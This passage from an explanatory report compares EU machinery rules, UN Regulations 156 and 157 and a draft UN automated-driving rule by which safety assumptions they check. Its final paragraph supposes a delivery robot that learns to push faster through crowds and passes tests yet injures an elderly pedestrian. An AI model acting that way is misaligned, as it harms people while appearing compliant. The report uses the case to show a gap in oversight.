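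The limit on movement is a hard constraint that a safety filter can enforce. The risk assessment checks the constraint assumption, since it covers whether a machine that stays within its limits could still hurt someone. The rule on correction only partly addresses the supervision assumption, because a person who can intervene may not do so. The operator in Tempe could also have braked at any time. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged. Makers of walking robots will probably have to meet these requirements before their own planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is ready.

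#### Automated driving under United Nations rules

Two UN regulations have been in force since January 2021 in countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to assess whether a software update affects functions that the authorities have approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval before releasing it. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, puts a behaviour bound into law. In its original version, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in visibly, as long as the time to collision is more than

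$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The regulation does not require the car to avoid every vehicle that cuts in closer than that. Together with the rule on handing control back to the driver, this covers the behaviour and supervision assumptions on certain roads, while the rule on updates mainly concerns the model.

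In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft for automated driving more generally, and planned for its parent body to vote on it that June. Under the draft, manufacturers would need a safety case, an audit of their safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. A safety case could cover all five assumptions, but how well it does so will depend on what evidence assessors accept.

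| Rules | Status | What the manufacturer must show | Assumptions mainly checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Available; guidance reissued in August 2025 | Planned changes pass tests agreed in advance | Model |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The machine keeps to its task and space as it learns, and people can correct it | Constraint, supervision |
| UN Regulations 156 and 157 | In force since January 2021 | Updates preserve approved functions; the car handles specified traffic and handovers | Model, behaviour, supervision |

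The main requirements in these rules do not include predicting how people will change their habits. Suppose a delivery robot learns that pedestrians step aside, and starts to move faster through crowds. It could stay within its movement space and pass tests with agile volunteers, but still hurt an elderly man who can't step aside in time. Monitoring after release could reveal the danger if the company counted how often people had to jump out of the way, but the company would have to know to look for this.
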